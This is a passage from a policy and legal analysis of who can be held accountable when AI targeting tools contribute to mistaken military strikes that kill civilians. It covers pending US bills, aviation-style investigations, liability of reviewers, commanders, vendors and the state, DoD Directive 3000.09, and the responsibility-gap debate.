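The two adopted measures would be of little help to someone investigating a strike. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes the first as standards against threats such as tampering and theft. The second prevents the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

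Senator Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is the closest proposal to what investigators need. The department could not deploy AI for lethal targeting without logging and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review", and it would have to identify the people accountable for each application. But the bill requires logging only "as appropriate to the application". Contractors would have to report mostly thefts, tampering and dangerous model behaviour, so a mistaken strike might not count as a reportable incident.

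Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed focus more on checks before anything goes wrong. Under their U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, each approval would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant" of the approved system. A new model would therefore not need its own approval if it counted as a variant. The bill also exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so officials might argue that it does not cover targeting software.

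The House's reporting programme has advanced furthest. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, called it the first of its kind but short on detail. The defence bill, now stalled, included the programme when it passed the House in July, according to *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026), published by Jacobs' office. Jacobs and two colleagues also introduced the programme as a separate bill, which went to committee on 31 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026).

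Under the House Armed Services Committee's May draft, the programme would cover events in which an AI system "causes unintended operational, safety, or security harm", as well as some near misses. In a case like the invented clinic, a command could say that the tool had worked properly, that a bad record caused the deaths, and that it had nothing to report. The command would then have decided the cause before anyone had examined the logs. Jacobs's office says the programme would cover risks from people and machines working together, but the May definition does not mention them. A better rule would require a report whenever civilians die in a strike on a target that an AI tool had proposed or described, whatever the suspected cause.

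### The comparison with aviation

Civil aviation has much more specific rules about recording data. US regulations require newer airliners to record at least 88 measurements, such as airspeed and the position of the controls, and to keep at least the last 25 hours of data. No published rule appears to set a comparable list for military targeting software.

Aviation also separates safety investigations from the assignment of blame. Under the main international standard, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole aim of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board leads these investigations. The manufacturer and the airline supply engineers, but the board writes the conclusions. People suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, though they can use much of the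 factual material behind it. This arrangement might also suit investigations of AI-assisted strikes, since it gives investigators the vendor's expertise without letting the vendor decide the cause.

The US Air Force runs two investigations after serious crashes of its own aircraft. A safety board can promise witnesses that commanders will not use their statements to discipline them. A second board gathers evidence that the service can publish and lawyers can use. Both boards receive factual evidence such as flight data. After a mistaken strike, a single command investigation usually covers both the causes and the conduct of individuals. Commands remove findings about individuals before sharing the lessons, but they do so after witnesses worried about discipline have decided how much to say.

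This protection can shield people who are at fault. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case admits to a safety board that they saw the warning and didn't bother to check it. If commanders can't use the admission and have no other evidence, the reviewer escapes discipline. Senior officers could also prefer the protected inquiry because it keeps their own mistakes private, and bereaved families might learn nothing.

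The objection is strong against protecting everything, but much weaker against protecting only what witnesses say in confidence. In the clinic case, the logs would still show the warning and its dismissal, so a disciplinary inquiry would not need the confession. Aviation also limits leniency. A US scheme that lets pilots report their own violations spares them a penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and involved neither a crime nor an accident.

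The House draft gives fairly narrow protection to people who report in good faith. It forbids the department to punish them "on the basis of that report alone", so commanders could still act on other evidence. It also provides for sharing logs and model data within the reporting programme, but does not specify whether an officer investigating a strike could obtain them. Congress would need to settle that if it wants the programme to help establish why civilians died.

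## Who can be held responsible when an AI tool contributed

Even complete logs can only show what happened before a mistaken strike. To hold somebody responsible, a court or commander also needs a rule that the person broke, and usually some proof of what the person knew or should have known. Nobody can prosecute or sue the software, so those who might be held responsible are the people and institutions that made it, bought it, supplied its data or relied on it.

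In the earlier invented example, an old record listed a clinic as a vehicle depot, a tool gave it a score of 0.91, and a reviewer approved it after 41 seconds. The reviewer, the owner of the record, the lawyer, the commander, the officials who bought the tool, the vendor and the state may all have had some part in the patients' deaths.

### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

A war crime is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove after a mistake. The Rome Statute requires intent, so even a careless mistake of fact is a defence if it means the attackers did not intend to attack civilians or a civilian building. A reviewer who sincerely believed the clinic was a depot would therefore have a good defence at the International Criminal Court. The court has no automatic jurisdiction over a US strike in Iran, because neither country has joined it. Iran could accept its jurisdiction,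 but that would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution.

Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, as a basis for conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Human Rights Watch uses the same standard for Minab, and wants investigators to ask what those responsible knew, or should have known, about the school.

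An AI tool could make recklessness easier to prove. Prosecutors normally have to infer what an officer knew, but the tool's log might record that the officer dismissed a warning about old data. The same log can help the defence, since a high score for the target is some evidence that the officer believed it was military.

Under US military law, for offences that don't depend on a specific intent, a mistaken belief is a defence only if it was reasonable as well as honest. Whether it was reasonable to trust a score of 0.91 depends on what instructors had told the user about the tool. If the department had certified the tool for buildings of this kind, trusting it may have been reasonable, and investigators should then look at whoever signed the certificate.

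Courts are supposed to judge such decisions on the information available at the time. A US tribunal at Nuremberg applied this rule in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. It acquitted him on that charge but convicted him on others. AI may make the rule stricter. If a tool can compare a record with last week's satellite image in seconds, that image is more readily available than before, and a commander who has the tool but doesn't use it has a weaker excuse than one without it.

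Dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge against someone in uniform, because negligence is enough to convict. If the negligence causes a death, the maximum punishment includes 18 months' confinement. Actual penalties can be much lighter. In 2002 a US fighter pilot, Harry Schmidt, killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan after mistaking their night exercise for an attack. Prosecutors first charged him with manslaughter. In 2004 an Air Force general found him guilty of dereliction, reprimanded him and took about $5,700 of his pay.

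| Candidate | Main legal route | Fault to prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | Discipline, or court-martial for dereliction | Negligence | Followed the procedure with the time and information available |
| Owner of the target data | Discipline or dismissal, or court-martial if in uniform | Negligence or poor performance | Others had a duty to check the record before the strike |
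| Legal adviser | Professional discipline or dereliction | Negligence, or knowledge for complicity in a crime | The folder described a lawful target |
| Approving commander | Dereliction, a war-crimes charge or command responsibility | From negligence up to intent, depending on the charge | Relied honestly and reasonably on staff |
| Officials who bought the tool or cut safeguards | Dismissal or political penalties | No fixed legal test | Budget and policy choices are lawful, and remote from the strike |
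| Vendor | Suit for damages, or a claim by the government | Negligence, a defective product, breach of contract or a false statement | The government approved the design |
| State | International claim for reparation | A breach of international law, without individual guilt | The mistake was reasonable, or no court has jurisdiction |

### From the analyst to the commander

The analyst or operator is usually the easiest person to find, because the system records who clicked. But a prosecutor in the clinic case would have to identify a duty that the reviewer breached in those 41 seconds. If the only written duty was to review the entry, the reviewer fulfilled it. A rule requiring the reviewer to open a recent image would make the case much simpler, whether or not it ended in a conviction.

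People responsible for target data have been disciplined in one case. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Central Intelligence Agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody stood trial. The agency had proposed the target and got its location wrong, so its error was directly connected to the deaths.

The owner of a record that has been wrong for years can argue that planners and commanders should have checked it. An AI tool weakens this defence a little, because an owner who knows that software can turn records into proposed targets within seconds can more easily foresee that an outdated one will get somebody killed. After Minab, a critic named Baker wrote that some people had failed to update a database and that "other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal", according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

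The lawyer's best defence is that the folder described a depot. To establish negligence, an investigator would have to show that a careful lawyer would have asked for more information. A score with no explanation gives a lawyer reason to ask how old the evidence is and whether anyone tested the tool on similar buildings. But few lawyers could evaluate the answers without help, and a lawyer is hard to punish for not asking unless a rule requires it.

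An officer can accept responsibility for a strike without having committed an offence. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between reports might have helped, but he opposes letting a machine decide. An army can expect the same candour from anyone who approves a target that software proposed, but it would still need an inquiry to find out whether that person was the one at fault.

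Command responsibility is a poor fit for cases where a commander approved a bad target, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Under this doctrine, commanders are criminally liable if they had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known that the subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. A reviewer who made an honest mistake probably committed no crime, and software is not a subordinate that can commit one. The doctrine would matter if a commander learned that reviewers were approving targets they believed might be civilian, and did nothing.

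The US code of military justice has no separate article on command responsibility, so prosecutors would probably have to charge a US commander with dereliction or with taking part in the crime. Yet Congress wrote the "should have known" standard into the law for military commissions, which try foreign enemies. It is hard to justify a narrower rule for American commanders than for enemy commanders.

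### Officials who bought the tool or cut the safeguards

A civilian official can do more than any reviewer to determine how many errors get through, but faces much less legal risk. The military's offence of dereliction doesn't normally apply to civilian officials. The Rome Statute's test for holding civilian superiors responsible is harder to meet than its test for commanders, because prosecutors must show that the official knew of subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A federal statute also protects government employees from most personal suits over negligence at work.

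Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon has neglected safeguards. The Government Accountability Office found that the office meant to oversee responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials also told the auditors that weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The department's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

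None of this establishes that an untested tool caused a particular death. An official can always argue that a fully staffed office might have missed the fault too, and would often be right. But AI makes the link between a policy choice and a strike more direct. If an official waives a test, every headquarters receives the same untested version of the tool, and replaying the case could show whether the test would have caught the fault.

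President Trump's memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), states that commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" at every level, but the passage is about civil liberties and the privacy of Americans. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court, so a family in Minab could not use it to sue.

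### The vendor

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom force is directed, even when the force is misdirected, and that letting the companies be sued would undermine that rule.

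The Supreme Court has since narrowed such protection. Winston Hencely, a US soldier, sued the contractor Fluor after one of its employees carried out a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan in 2016. In April 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that the case could go ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), federal law blocks a claim under state law if the contractor's conduct can count as the government's own, but not if the contractor failed to carry out the government's instructions.

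The contract for a targeting tool could therefore determine who pays. Suppose it requires a visible warning whenever a record is more than two years old, and the vendor ships a version without one. A claim over the clinic would then resemble Hencely's. If officials had asked the vendor to hide the warning because users found it annoying, the vendor would have a strong defence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a manufacturer is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Precise specifications are harder to write for machine learning, because a contract can specify an error rate but can't list in advance how a model will classify every building.

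A foreign family would still face obstacles that Hencely did not. Judges may refuse to examine a decision to attack, and the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. The dissenting justices objected to Hencely's suit partly because it could expose sensitive documents and take up the time of serving troops. That objection would be much stronger in a case about how the United States chooses targets.

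The military's own report could help the family's lawyers. Hencely relied largely on the Army's investigation of the bombing, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). A vendor therefore has a reason to care what an investigating officer writes, and perhaps to be less open in interviews.

The government can also bring a claim against a vendor for breach of contract, or under the False Claims Act if the company knowingly or recklessly misstated test results to get paid. The act allows triple damages, but the money goes to the government and any whistleblower, not to the dead patients' families.

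A vendor's responsibility also depends on how much control it has over its software. In his memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military understandably wants software that works during a war. But a vendor that finds a fault and can't fix it without permission has done most of its duty once it warns the department. If officials then leave the old version running, they should bear the blame.

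### The state

In principle, the simplest route is to hold the state responsible under international law. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The claimant has to prove that the state broke an obligation, but not which person was at fault. Human Rights Watch points out that a government responsible for violating the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

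The use of software makes almost no difference to whether a strike counts as the state's act. A government cannot disown a strike because a program proposed the target, just as it could not if a sergeant had proposed it. The dispute would be over whether forces took feasible precautions and whether, as the United States maintains, an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state.

Finding a court is difficult. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States did not accept legal liability but agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. Iran had based its case partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship, which the United States ended in 2019. Iran now has no obvious way to bring the Minab strike before the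 court without US consent.

US courts are mostly closed to such claims too. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes combatant activities in wartime, many discretionary decisions and any claim arising in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the last exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the negligent act took place in the US. An analyst's mistake in Washington therefore can't support a claim under the Act if the missile lands in Iran. In 2010 an appeals court also dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed, because the judges considered the choice of target a political question.

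### What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires

The rule people cite most often in this debate is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal Department of Defense policy that replaced a 2012 version. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The department does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

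Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The design of both kinds must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever commanders or operators use force, and the people who authorise or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

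The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop". The phrase was absent from the department's policy before the 2023 revision, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, by the US think tank CSIS. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

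The directive probably doesn't cover a tool that only advises a headquarters, because it applies to weapon systems and exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them. The directive would therefore apply if a tank's gunsight highlighted a building, but probably not if a map application in an office did.

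Lawmakers seem to share this reading. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the revised directive would guard against the risks of using recommendations from decision-support tools (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

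CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. But its suggested definition covers only an agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. On a strict reading, this would exclude a tool that needs a person to approve each proposal with a click. A better test would be whether the software's output can put a place on a target list.

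Even for weapons, the key phrase is vague. US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The vagueness is reasonable for weapons as different as a ship's missile defences and a small drone, but it makes prosecution difficult because it is hard to convict an officer of dereliction when nobody has defined the duty.

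Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then pursues the tanks individually in a way that violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible. This particular doubt doesn't arise in a strike on a fixed clinic, because the target doesn't move.

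### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers were worrying about this well before militaries had targeting software like Maven. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently predict and control it.
2. Some machines learn as they operate, so neither the maker nor the user can sufficiently predict or control what they do.
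3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things these machines do.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame programmers for choices they couldn't foresee, or commanders for choices they didn't control.
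3. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.
4. Therefore using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow's argument does not apply directly to the clinic, because a person chose to attack it. Matthias' second premise may well be true of the tool, since nobody could predict that it would give this building a score of 0.91. But the reviewer didn't need to predict the score, because it was on the screen before anyone fired. Commanders can't predict what an informant will tell them either, but they are still responsible for acting on it.

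Sparrow's first premise is also open to doubt. Careful people sometimes kill civilians through mistakes that nobody could reasonably have avoided. Most people would call that a tragedy without concluding that the method of fighting was unjust. Sparrow could strengthen the argument by replying that a weapon that routinely causes such deaths is different from one that causes them occasionally.

The argument has more force when approval is only nominal. According to Small Wars Journal, The New Yorker reported that a person using Maven needs four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. A reviewer who has 40 seconds and no second source can exercise very little judgement, and has hardly more control than someone who switched on an autonomous weapon. But somebody decided to allow only 40 seconds, so responsibility moves to whoever set the pace, chose the threshold or left the headquarters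 short of staff. Those people could foresee that some errors would get through, even if they couldn't foresee that this clinic would be hit.

An older difficulty remains, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find one whose contribution was bad enough to deserve blame. For example, a data owner, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander might each have a decent reason to think that one of the others has checked a recent image. If none of them has, the clinic's patients may die even though nobody did anything outrageous.

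A 1994 case shows how shared fault can complicate a prosecution. Two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had misidentified the helicopters, a radar aircraft's crew had failed to warn them, and the units involved had poor arrangements for sharing flight plans. Only Jim Wang, a captain on the radar aircraft, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him.

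Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the institution behind it, even when the operator had little control. A log that names the reviewer and records a 41-second review would make it very easy to blame the reviewer in this way.

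The military's record only partly supports Elish's account. The investigation of the 2015 Kunduz strike named a general among those who might deserve discipline, and nobody was punished for the Baghuz or Kabul strikes. So far, it seems more common for nobody to be blamed than for the most junior person to be, though that could change once software records every click.

Critics of the argument that AI creates a responsibility gap have good replies. People still make the decisions, those who buy and check the tools have duties too, and the state remains liable whoever made the mistake. These replies are more convincing in moral philosophy than in court, because criminal liability depends on individual fault, the official who set the pace of targeting has usually committed no offence, and the state can rarely be sued. For tools that only advise, lawmakers could close most of the gap.

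### Proposals for closing the gap

Assigning each target record a named owner would be easy and would give investigators somewhere to start. The owner would have to confirm by a fixed date, using new evidence, that the building was still what the record described. But a name alone could create the scapegoat that Elish warns about. Checking 10,000 records a year at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, too many for one person. The rule would need enough staff, and the software should stop offering a record as a target if nobody confirmed it in time. A real base might then drop off the list until somebody checked it.

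Minimum standards for human review would address approval that is given in name only. Several bills come close to setting such standards but don't specify what a reviewer must do. The Senate committee's text would preserve "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase also used to describe a provision by Senator Mark Kelly (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo.

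A commander can give final approval for a strike without knowing anything about the building. A more useful rule would require the reviewer of a fixed target to open a recent image, read the original source and write down why the target is military. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 342 targets a day, spending 20 minutes on each would take 114 hours, or roughly 15 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing rejected candidates would take more time, but this is a small staff for a command running a war. Troops under fire would need a shorter procedure.

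Vendor duties are most useful before a sale. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that systems meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the government awards a contract. Vendors would also have to document known failures and suitable uses. ARI regards brittleness and opacity as design problems, not operator problems, and argues that once a system is in use, it is largely too late to fix the conditions for oversight. The argument is persuasive for a hidden warning or an untested model, but less so for an outdated record, which would cause errors in a well-designed tool too.

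Contracts should also require vendors to report faults discovered later. After the Hencely ruling, a clear duty to report might also expose vendors to damages if they failed to do so. Contractors would probably charge more for the risk, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that they were already expected to reconsider their pricing. Congress could remove this exposure by giving contractors broader protection, one of the options the Congressional Research Service sets out.

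The most ambitious proposal would make states pay without proof that any individual was at fault. Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who blamed the Pentagon rather than AI for Minab, proposed liability for "war torts" in a 2016 article on autonomous weapons. Domestic law often makes companies pay for harm from dangerous activities, such as blasting, even when they were careful, and Crootof would apply a similar rule to states in war. Families wouldn't have to prove what a reviewer saw on a classified screen, and governments would have a financial reason to prevent errors.

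Governments are unlikely to agree to this soon, because they would worry about false claims from hostile states and about paying for lawful attacks. Officials might also come to treat compensation as the price of a strike. A smaller version looks more achievable. Congress could create a fund that pays fixed sums whenever the department accepts that it killed civilians by mistake. At the lower rate from the 1996 airliner settlement, 156 deaths at Minab would cost $23.4 million, without adjusting for inflation. But tying payments to the department's own findings would give it another reason not to accept that it caused a death.

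That is one reason to pair any such fund with an independent investigation. An investigator inside the chain of command has little standing to ask why an official left an oversight office mostly empty or accepted a vendor's test results. An outside body could examine those decisions. Congress would need to decide whether families could use the body's conclusions in court, as Hencely used the Army's, or only its factual evidence, as in US aviation cases. The aviation rule is probably better, because vendors and officers would have less reason to withhold information from investigators, and families could still obtain the facts.
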